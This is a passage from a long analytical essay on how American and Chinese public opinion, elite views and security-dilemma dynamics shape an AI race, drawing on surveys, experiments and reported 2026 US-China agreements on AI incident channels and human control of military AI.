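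An earlier survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, had a similar result. About 91% of respondents wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large AI model used in social services. Only 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% supported pausing all research into large models. Support for a pause was higher among Americans, at 58% to 61% in a 2023 YouGov poll, depending on the wording.

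Chinese respondents seem to like rules more than delay, so they might turn against rules they saw as a handicap. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg report a seven-country experiment from December 2025 in which Chinese respondents strongly backed regulation but showed no statistically clear preference for safety over innovation. But this doesn't show that fear of America is the reason. The pause in the student survey was worldwide, so American companies would have stopped too. Some students may have opposed it because it would have frozen the American lead, but many may have thought AI was too useful to delay. According to Asterisk, more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans.

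People in China may not see regulation as a handicap. Their government also finances laboratories and plans the industry, so "regulated by the Chinese government" could suggest help in catching up with the United States. Supporting regulation was also the politically safe answer. Corvino and Li acknowledge this, but they point out that 82% of American adults also supported government regulation in 2022, without facing that pressure.

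People in China also hear less of the case against rapid development. Lawfare warns against taking Chinese acceptance of AI at face value, because the government censors material it considers politically sensitive, including articles arguing that widespread use of AI will lower the quality of creative work. Chinese respondents to a poll that named the United States as the likely winner would therefore be weighing a familiar fear of falling behind against a less familiar fear of AI. Their support for safety rules might drop further than it does among Americans, but until someone runs such a poll, the American results are evidence only about Americans.

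## Can people who fear a rival still support agreements with it?

Security-dilemma theory predicts that people who fear a rival will be less willing to support restraint, but that inspections will persuade many of them to accept it. On trade, at least, people can fear a rival and still want to cooperate with it. *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (Montanaro, 2026) reports a May poll by NPR, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos. Americans largely saw China as an economic rival seeking global dominance, but they also wanted strong trade with it and lower tariffs.

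American Compass, a conservative think tank, found the same mixture before President Trump's May 2026 summit in Beijing. It classed 39% of Americans as "China Hawks", people who see China as a rival or adversary and oppose both Chinese investment and chip exports to China. Even the hawks preferred a deal to increase economic cooperation over a hard line that would separate the two economies, by 55% to 24%. Americans overall preferred the deal by 66% to 12%.

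Trade agreements with a rival are easy to support, though. Cheaper goods benefit people straight away, and if China breaks a promise to buy soybeans, Americans are poorer but no less safe. An agreement on AI might require Americans to give up an advantage they think protects them.

### Three texts about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe put that sacrifice to Americans in a survey experiment they published in 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes it. All respondents read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. A control group read nothing else. The other respondents each read one of three short news articles:

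- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for example through joint work between laboratories or common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

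On average, Americans weakly supported both more military AI investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so support for one barely predicted support for the other. This counts against the idea that people want either to race or to cooperate. But only 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment.

The articles had little effect on readers' opinions. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, and its readers agreed more with cooperation than with investment. Neither the nationalist article nor Hawking's appeal had a clear effect on agreement with either statement. The nationalist article may have had no clear effect because even the control group had just read about Chinese spending on AI weapons. The difference between Musk's warning and Hawking's is harder to explain, since both articles described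 the same danger. Testing three articles on two statements gave six chances to find an effect, so at the usual 5% threshold the probability of at least one false positive is about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶, if the six tests were independent). The result for Musk's article needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

If the effect is real, it supports half of the prediction about people who fear the race itself. They became less supportive of arms, but not clearly more supportive of working with China.

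Zhang and Dafoe also asked how likely it was that the two countries could cooperate on particular AI problems, with each respondent considering three out of five. The average estimate was highest for value alignment (making AI systems pursue aims that people share), at 48%, and lowest for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties, at 40%. Even the highest estimate is below the two-thirds trust that a country needed before holding back in the stag hunt example, although thinking that two countries can cooperate is not quite the same as trusting one of them to keep its word. Americans were evidently willing to support cooperation that they thought would probably fail.

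Americans gave these answers before ChatGPT existed and before Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Musk has since started an AI company and worked for the Trump administration, so his warning might now persuade different people. The tendency to rate China above the United States in AI seems to have lasted. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 52% rated Chinese AI research as above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% for American research. When Pew Research Center asked Americans to compare the two countries in June 2026, they were still more likely to put China ahead.

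### National or international rules?

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in China, the United States and five other countries (Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa). They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random. Respondents saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied at the national or international level.

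The main estimate, called a marginal mean, is the share of times people chose a proposal with a given feature, averaged over every combination of the other features. A feature that made no difference would score 50%. Across the seven countries, proposals aimed at safety beat those aimed at innovation by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56% to 44%. The gap between international and national rules was about a quarter as large, with people choosing international proposals about 51.5% of the time.

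These figures understate people's preferences somewhat, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same level, so people couldn't choose between national and international rules. In the remaining pairs, I calculate that the international proposal won about 53% of choices, which suggests the public leans only slightly towards international rules. The same calculation gives safety about 61%. The proposal shown first won 55.8% of the time, so position mattered more than whether the rules were national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg balanced the features across both positions, which keeps the preference for the first proposal from biasing the estimates.

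The preference for international rules comes from countries that are not leading the AI race. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain favoured them, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with research on trade and the environment, which finds that people's views of cooperation reflect their country's competitive position. Citizens of a leading country may feel they have more to lose from international rules, while citizens of a country without frontier AI companies have more reason to want a say in them.

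Fear of a rival is another possible explanation, but the experiment can't test it. The term "international level" didn't specify which countries would take part, so an American might have pictured an agreement with Europe and Japan, or a United Nations agency. Chinese respondents may trust their own government more than foreign ones. They also showed one of the strongest preferences for government rules over company rules. People can prefer national regulation and still want talks between Beijing and Washington, which most of the Chinese students in Corvino and Li's survey seemed to favor.

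Whether people preferred national or international rules depended less on their attitudes to AI than on their attitudes to working with other countries. People who saw AI as a risk preferred safety over innovation more strongly than people who saw it as an opportunity, but the two groups differed less on whether rules should be national or international. The preference for international rules was stronger among internationalists, whom Lundgren and Tallberg identified by asking whether their country should work with others on global problems even at some cost to its sovereignty. Fear of AI therefore seems to increase support for safety without doing much to increase support for a treaty. A frightening AI accident might not push the two publics towards an agreement, although people who fear a race between countries might react differently from people who fear the technology.

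People preferred international rules more strongly for proposals about warfare than for those about the workplace or policing. This suggests that distrust of other countries is not the main influence, since distrust should have made people most reluctant to share control over weapons. Lundgren and Tallberg think people responded this way because the effects of military AI so obviously cross borders. However, the result combines all seven countries, five of which favoured international rules in general.

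### Cooperating without trust

Governments that distrust each other can still cooperate if inspections or reassurance take the place of trust. Reassurance works only if a state takes a step that a peaceful state could risk but a hostile one would not want to take. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a model in which such a step always exists, however suspicious the two sides are at the start. Offensive realists, who think states have to assume the worst about each other, disagree. They argue that a step large enough to prove anything would be too dangerous for a peaceful state, while a smaller one would involve so little risk that a hostile state would take it too.

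*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested Kydd's model in a laboratory with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. A computer assigned each player a peaceful or hostile role and paired the players at random. They earned the following amounts.

| What happens | Peaceful player earns | Hostile player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both players cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
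| The other player cooperates and this one does not | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Neither cooperates | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| This player cooperates and the other does not | $0 | $0 |

Peaceful players do best when both cooperate, as in the stag hunt, while hostile players do best by exploiting a partner who cooperates. Players knew their own type, but they knew only the probability that their partner was peaceful. This probability, the level of trust, was one third, one half or two thirds. Each pair played two rounds. The final round paid the amounts in the table, and the opening round paid those amounts multiplied by a number, α, between 0.2 and 2.

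Suppose trust is one third. A hostile player who pretends to be peaceful in the opening round gives up $0.33 × α, whatever the partner does. If the partner is peaceful and believes the pretense, the pretender earns $1 in the final round instead of $0.33. That $0.67 gain has a one-in-three chance, so it is worth about $0.22 on average, and the hostile player profits from pretending only when α is below two thirds.

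A peaceful player who cooperates in the opening round gains $0.33 × α if the partner is peaceful and loses the same amount if the partner is hostile. With trust at one third, the player loses $0.11 × α on average in that round. But cooperating also gives the player a one-in-three chance of earning an extra $0.67 in the final round, worth about $0.22 on average. Cooperating is therefore worth the risk as long as α is below 2.

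When α is between two thirds and 2, only peaceful players should cooperate in the opening round. This identifies them as peaceful, so they can cooperate safely in the final round. The opening step has to be large enough to deter a hostile player from cooperating but small enough not to scare a peaceful one.

The students behaved partly as Kydd's model predicts. Pairs of peaceful players were most likely to cooperate in the final round when the opening round had moderate stakes. Cooperating in the opening round was also a stronger sign that a player was peaceful when players stood to lose more by cooperating. When α was 0.2, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in that round were peaceful, compared with almost 85% when α was 2.

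But the players cooperated much less than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions to favour cooperation, and in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, two peaceful players should always have ended up cooperating. When trust was one third, such pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even with middling stakes. Initial mistrust mattered a great deal in the laboratory, although Kydd had argued that it need not matter because suspicious states can begin with smaller steps.

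For the United States and China, this suggests that distrust could ruin an agreement even if both governments wanted one. The comparison has limits, because the students were playing for cents and could not talk to each other, while governments have advisers, months to decide and ways to explain themselves. A peaceful player also had nothing to inspect and had to infer the partner's intentions from a single move, whereas an inspector could count chips in a data centre.

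However, AI is hard to inspect. Replying to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier. The Chinese scholar Qi Haotian, replying to the same essay, recommends starting with small, separate measures and building trust through practice. The laboratory results support starting small when trust is low, but they also suggest that agreeing to a measure that requires almost no sacrifice is weak evidence of a government's good intentions, because a government with bad intentions would agree to it too.

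### Support for particular treaties

Asking people to see a treaty from the other side might also make up for a lack of trust. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Don Casler and Dylan Groves asked nearly 5,000 Americans whether the United States should ratify an invented but realistic treaty with either China or India, on either climate change or the spread of nuclear weapons. Before answering, a randomly chosen group considered the treaty from the point of view of the other country's leader.

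Overall, this made very little difference. The effect was much larger among independents and moderate Republicans, who hold weaker views than committed partisans and start out less supportive of international cooperation than Democrats. These groups might decide whether a treaty has majority support, so a small average effect could still matter politically.

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found that perspective taking could make people favour escalation. Their respondents were reacting to a rival's behaviour in a dispute, while Casler and Groves offered an agreement that the other leader was presumably willing to sign. Perhaps people can imagine a rival's good intentions more easily when they are considering a treaty. Casler and Groves also found that the exercise worked mainly by making people feel warmer towards the other country, and hardly at all through strategic reasoning. Support based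 on warmth could disappear after a cyberattack or a collision at sea. People should support an agreement for longer if they are relying on inspections, which are meant for countries they don't like.

Neither treaty was about AI. CISSM, a research centre on international security at the University of Maryland, asked Americans about a more closely related treaty, which would ban the development of lethal autonomous weapons and create an international agency to enforce the ban. Respondents first judged arguments on both sides. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that limits on the United States and its allies could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 74% supported the treaty, with no significant difference between the parties.

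At least a third of respondents must therefore have found an argument against the treaty convincing and supported it anyway. Security-dilemma theory predicts this if enforcement calms the fear of cheating. It also fits Gallup's finding that some Americans oppose autonomous weapons only as long as other countries do not have them, because a treaty is meant to keep it that way. But CISSM asked about a single treaty, which included the agency, so we can't tell from its survey how many supporters would have dropped their support without enforcement. The question also did not name China.

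A better test would ask people whether they support an agreement between the United States and China to limit or pause the most powerful AI systems. One random group would read that inspectors from each country could visit the other's data centres, and another would read that each government had only promised to comply. If the theory is right, inspections should increase support most among the people who fear China most. Most of the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups favoured a binding international agreement, which gives some reason to expect this.

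### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Experts from the United States and China had been discussing AI for years before their leaders did much about it. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's CISS have held 14 rounds of a Track 2 dialogue, in which scholars and former officials talk without committing their governments. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces the official talks that ran alongside the dialogue. The governments held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons.

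Trump and Xi took the subject up again in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. It was a modest start. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither country's official summary mentioned their competition over technology. The summit also produced a Board of Trade, but according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, it seems to cover only "non-sensitive goods", leaving out AI, advanced chips and export controls.

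Xi's visit to Washington in September went further. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries would hold the next round of the dialogue in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said both leaders had adopted Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still refers to AI. This difference in wording is harmless, but a similar disagreement over what counts as an "incident" would be harmful.

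In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government promised to slow down. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

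The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Xiao warns that as AI systems become more autonomous, governments will find it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack. Chan adds that terrorists or criminals could make an attack look as if it came from the other country. In either case, a quick message might stop a government from retaliating and keep the public from reacting as Americans did when they read about a deadly collision in Dafoe and colleagues' experiment.

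Agreeing to the channel offers little reassurance because it requires a government to give up very little. Using it could offer more, because a government that tells its rival about a serious failure in one of its own models gives away valuable information, which a hostile government would be less willing to do.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the trip's major achievements. The understanding appears to extend the 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later, neither side had explained how it would work.

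The promise to keep humans in charge of machines that kill matches public opinion better than anything else the two governments agreed to. But the Chinese and American publics, like the others that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed, lean towards accepting such machines for defence even though they object to them in principle. A government that quietly broke the promise might therefore not face much anger at home. A breach would also be hard to detect, because a drone with a human supervisor looks the same from outside as one without, and the supervisor may take only a second to approve each strike.

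The US and Chinese governments have been about as cautious about wider rules as their citizens. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, neither public clearly preferred international regulation. Neither government signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, according to The Next Web. The Paris Call also promises shared alerts about serious incidents, which Washington and Beijing had already agreed to exchange with each other. They may have objected to its promise of outside testing, or they may have preferred a private arrangement to one in which other countries had a say.

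## Do public fears move governments, or follow them?

Both governments are cautious about international AI rules, and their citizens hold similar views, but this doesn't show that either influenced the other. Leaders may be responding to the public, the public may have learned its views from leaders, or both may be reacting to the same events. Public fear adds to an AI race only if leaders act on it or expect to suffer for ignoring it.

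In a democracy, leaders can adjust their policies to what voters want, or voters can choose leaders who already agree with them. Tomz and colleagues (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, tested both possibilities. They asked members of the Israeli parliament to consider an international crisis, and randomly varied the information they gave about public opinion. The parliamentarians were more willing to use military force when they heard that the public favoured it. They also believed that going against the public would be very damaging politically. In a separate experiment, citizens in Israel and the United States judged parties and candidates whose features varied at random. Security policy influenced their choices as much as economic and religious policy, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience.

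Few experiments have real politicians as subjects, so this one is good evidence that public opinion can affect decisions about war. It is weaker evidence about AI, because most voters will never hear about a chip licence or a change in testing rules, whereas they soon find out whether their country has gone to war.

*Atomic Responsiveness*, a later experiment with British parliamentarians and with American and British government employees in policy roles, found a similar effect for nuclear weapons. In hypothetical scenarios where public support for a nuclear strike was high, participants were more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. Public opinion had less effect when the scenario involved retaliation, perhaps because officials feel they have less choice after an attack. Leaders who think a rival is already racing to build AI may also feel they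 have less choice, which would make public opinion matter less to them.

Participants also took another country's nuclear threats more seriously when that country's public supported them, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025). If the same is true of AI, a poll showing that Americans want autonomous weapons could alarm Chinese officials before the United States has built any. Public opinion would then contribute to a spiral without first changing American policy.

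### Do leaders react differently from voters?

Leaders might act as the public would without listening to it, because both react to events in similar ways. Kertzer compared the effects of 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tested on both ordinary citizens and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the effects on the two groups differed significantly in only 19 cases, or about 12%. Kertzer concluded that political scientists exaggerate the gap between elites and the public.

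Elites and the public also hold similar opinions on foreign policy. Kertzer compared their answers to 1,504 survey questions from 1975 to 2018. After he adjusted for demographic differences, the correlation ranged from 0.76 to 0.90, depending on the year. Many of the gaps in the raw figures therefore come from the kinds of people who join the elite, and fewer from their expertise.

If elites and voters react alike, the experiments on provocation and perspective taking are also evidence about how governments behave. An official who learns that an American pilot has died in a collision may become more hawkish for the same reasons a voter would.

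But the count of 19 may make the two groups look more alike than they are. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the result, then checked how many treatments had worked at all. After removing unsuitable treatments and combining similar ones, they found that only 28 had a clear effect on the public and only 30 on elites. A treatment that changes nobody's mind will make elites and voters look the same, even if they would react very differently to a more persuasive one.

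Elites reacted differently to 12 (43%) of the 28 treatments that moved the public, and the public reacted differently to 19 (63%) of the 30 that moved elites. These shares probably overstate the gap, because treatments chosen for their large effect on one group are more likely to show a difference from the other. In the control groups, which received no treatment, Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of 0.87 between elite and public answers. It is therefore fairly well established that elites and voters hold similar views, but less certain that they react similarly to news, and an AI race depends on those reactions.

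Leaders also make decisions in groups, and in experiments by Kertzer and several colleagues, groups were just as prone as individuals to biases that favour hawkish choices. In another experiment, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less in response to new information. A committee that assumes China is determined to win the AI race may be slow to notice evidence that it isn't.

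A president's choice of advisers also matters. A study of 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 found that presidents were more likely to adopt confrontational policies the more hawks dominated the debate, even after accounting for the president's own views. Replacing a few White House advisers might therefore affect AI policy more than a large shift in public opinion.

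### The public that leaders imagine

Politicians who want to follow public opinion can misjudge it. Kertzer and four colleagues (2026) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy leaders with surveys of 13,687 members of the public, conducted between 2004 and 2024. The leaders included officials, academics, journalists and people from think tanks and interest groups. On 24 questions, the leaders estimated how many Americans held a particular view.

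Leaders' estimates of public opinion had almost no relation to the public's real answers, with a correlation of 0.06. In earlier studies of domestic issues, the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.97. Leaders consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. They underestimated support for trade, international institutions and military action abroad, whatever their own opinions.

The researchers then tested how well leaders could predict the effect of an endorsement. Members of the public and leaders read that an African country had invaded its neighbour, and that NATO either supported or opposed military action to drive the invaders out. NATO's support raised public approval of an American intervention by 19 percentage points, but leaders expected a rise of only 4. Elected politicians were not noticeably better than other leaders at judging public opinion.

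Mistakes like these may have changed policy before. The researchers cite a historical study of the American withdrawal from Somalia after the 1993 "Black Hawk Down" battle, which killed 18 American soldiers. It argues that the Clinton administration withdrew because officials assumed voters would turn against the mission, although polls showed Americans were more willing to continue than the White House thought.

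On AI, the same stereotype could lead officials to underestimate support for a treaty with China and never propose one. But it could also lead them to underestimate how much Americans would give up to compete. Almost all the leaders (97%) overestimated public opposition to "friendshoring", moving supply chains to allied countries even if prices rise. They assumed people would put their own finances first. Officials might similarly expect voters to complain about the cost of export controls that most would accept.

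Politicians also guess at the influence of the press. Heaton describes University of East Anglia research in which British politicians' beliefs about the media's power seemed to shape foreign policy more than the news coverage did. In the "Daily Mail test", for example, members of parliament imagine how a tabloid would present a decision before they make it. A minister who expects the headline "Britain surrenders AI to China" might reject a safety rule that most readers would support.

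### The race as an argument against rules

Governments and companies can also influence the public. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, argues that politicians and companies use the AI race as a reason to avoid regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race.

Abiri gives several examples from 2025. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation after its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The ban never became law. In a March submission to the government, OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told the government that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

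According to Abiri, giving up regulation makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow innovation substantially, and racing makes the country safer overall. He rejects all three assumptions. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country might permanently give up its safety rules for an advantage that lasts a few months. He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. And because AI capabilities spread quickly, he expects a country that builds dangerous systems without safeguards to supply those systems to its adversaries eventually.

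Abiri's case against a lasting lead is not conclusive. Two countries' AI models can get similar test scores even if one country reaches each new level first, as American companies have so far. Much of the research on whether regulation slows innovation concerns environmental rules, as Abiri acknowledges, and the effects of car exhaust standards may be a poor guide to the effects of testing AI models. His point that dangerous capabilities spread is stronger, because it gives even people who are very afraid of China a reason to want safeguards.

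Abiri thinks the argument persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. He also mentions a public ready to see competition everywhere, so even in his account, leaders did not create all of the fear. Companies and politicians may have extended Americans' older fear of Chinese hacking to AI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, goes further and argues in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is largely American-made. Rendall and colleagues, citing his later work on technology companies as "power brokers", write that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. They also note that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial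 general intelligence. If China had no comparable programme, Americans who feared losing that race would have learned the fear mainly from other Americans.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. China could compete hard to put AI into factories, exports and weapons without trying to build superintelligence before anyone else, so evidence that it wants to lead in AI does not refute the argument. China could still do harm even if it is not racing to superintelligence.

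There are real reasons to fear Chinese AI. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The legal scholar Angela Zhang, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that Beijing later used its crackdown on internet platforms to push technology companies towards fields such as AI. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China.

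China's armed forces are also interested in AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of Chinese military procurement documents that found a sustained interest in detecting American ships and satellites. It also cites a July 2026 investigation by The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde into military cooperation between China and Russia. The investigation described a proposal for Russia to trade combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. Ukrainian intelligence says a Russian drone has already benefited from the exchange.

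These are good reasons to protect American models from theft and to prepare for AI-enabled weapons. But they don't show that testing a chatbot before release would let China win. Someone can accept that the Chinese threat is real and still agree with Abiri that politicians and companies use it to defeat rules that have little to do with it.

### The president and the public in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, public opinion and the race argument were on opposite sides of a dispute over slowing AI. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed. The next day, reporters in Ireland asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever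 wins AI wins".

*Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Trump accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that winning would help deal with the risks. His allies dismissed the companies' concerns as exaggerated or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Members of a divided Congress proposed bills to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law by early December.

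Trump was not following the majority. In the AP-NORC poll later that month, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and Fortune reports that 67% disapproved of how he was handling the issue. He may have been listening mainly to Republicans, who cared more about competing with China, though just over half of them also thought AI was developing too fast.

Trump's refusal also complicates the view that the race argument mainly serves companies. The heads of leading AI companies asked for restraint, and the government answered with the argument about China that OpenAI had made in 2025. The industry was divided. Rendall and colleagues note that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was still calling in August for steps to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But officials who have heard for years that regulation helps China may now believe it, whatever the companies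 say, and some may have believed it from the beginning.

The majority may have had little effect partly because voters had no obvious way to enforce their wishes. Few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. Voters in the experiment by Tomz and colleagues could choose between candidates with different security policies, but someone who wanted slower AI development in 2026 may have had no such choice.

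Politicians were more responsive on data centres. Residents complained about lost farmland, water use and rising electricity bills, and both Republican and Democratic politicians began to distance themselves from new projects, though Trump continued to support them. A data centre visibly affects a particular district, and its opponents know whom to blame. Such opposition could slow AI development by limiting computing power, even if the people involved have no opinion about China.

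The dispute also roughly shows how far people follow party cues on AI. AP-NORC conducted its poll after Trump had rejected a slowdown, so he had evidently not persuaded most of his party. He may have persuaded some Republicans, but we can't tell how many without a matching poll from just before September 13. Republicans had also heard the opposite view from Musk, whom many of them also admire.

People need other cues when leaders on their own side disagree. In an experiment by Tyler Jost and Kertzer, Americans who received conflicting advice from cabinet members deferred heavily to those with military experience, even on nonmilitary issues. A retired general might therefore persuade more Republicans than the head of an AI company could, whether the warning was about losing control of AI or about China.

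Three months is a short time to judge whether a government responds to the public. Garekar thought significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident. If such an incident occurs, politicians may suddenly need a policy, and existing public support for safety rules could help decide which one they choose. In the short term, though, widespread public worry about AI did not slow development, and the president's view of the race with China had more influence.

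### The view inside government

Trump's position was also more extreme than that of many people who work on national security. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and outside experts between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 87% of respondents had served in the US government, for a median of ten years.

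When asked for the top three threats that AI poses to national security, 72% of respondents included its misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Most (54%) expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7% expected it to reduce that risk. Yet 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed. The stag hunt predicts this combination for people who fear a rival but would prefer mutual restraint.

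Of the 111 practitioners, 38% wanted a balance between speed and safety, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. The safety group was larger than the speed group by only three or four people, but only 2% of practitioners strongly prioritised speed. Among those who took a side, about 52% chose safety, a smaller share than in most public polls that posed a similar choice. Practitioners may give more weight to speed than voters do, but the questions were too different to be sure.

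That 2% is hard to reconcile with official policy. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June, a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and to bring the most advanced models into service faster. If the sample is at all representative, a fairly small group at the top pushed for speed without demand from the public or the wider national security community.

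However, the sample may not be representative. The institute invited about 350 people through professional networks and recommendations, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in AI risk. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. That could help explain why the median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The support for arms control may be too high for the same reason.

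Respondents' written answers suggest that companies can influence policy without first influencing public opinion. Many said that the government lacked the expertise to test AI systems itself and had to rely on what companies told it. One wrote that this allowed companies to shape policy for profit at the public's expense. If so, Abiri's account would explain part of what officials believe, even if voters' fears had other origins.

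Rules seem to make more progress when insiders agree on them. Nearly all the practitioners (96%) said only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from decisions to launch or detonate these weapons. It left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. The public also favors human control, so this episode can't show whose opinion mattered more, but the senators had little reason to fear opposition from either group.

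### Does Beijing follow nationalists or manage them?

Chinese leaders can fear an angry public even though they cannot lose an election. Susan Shirk, a former American diplomat, argued in *China: Fragile Superpower* (2007) that the Communist Party's insecurity at home makes its leaders afraid to look weak towards Japan, Taiwan or the United States. On this view, a Chinese leader who lost ground to America in AI might have to respond harshly even if he preferred to negotiate. Other scholars emphasise that the party controls schools, censors the news and decides who may protest. That control could let leaders encourage or quiet public anger as it suits them.

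The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss combined the two views in *Powerful Patriots* (2014). She argued that Beijing allows nationalist protests when it wants to show resolve and prevents them when it wants room to compromise. It allowed demonstrations in 1999, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter and the fighter's pilot died.

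Protests can convince a foreign government because allowing them is risky. A crowd that gathers to denounce America may turn against the party, and larger crowds are harder to send home. Leaders who encouraged the anger for their own purposes can therefore lose some of their freedom to make concessions.

Experiments suggest that this constraint is real but that leaders can often avoid it. In a 2019 study, Weiss and Allan Dafoe asked Chinese citizens to judge their government's conduct in territorial disputes. People disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of vague, tough language even if no action followed, and were more accepting of restraint when the government presented it as a step towards future success. Quek and Johnston's experiment on territorial concessions supports the same conclusion.

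Researchers disagree about how strong the nationalist pressure is. Johnston found in 2017 that surveys of Beijing residents since 1998 showed no steady rise in nationalism, and that young people were less nationalistic than their elders. Weiss found in 2019 that hawkish views on foreign policy were common, especially among the young. The two findings are compatible, because people can feel no more superior to foreigners than their parents did and still want more military spending.

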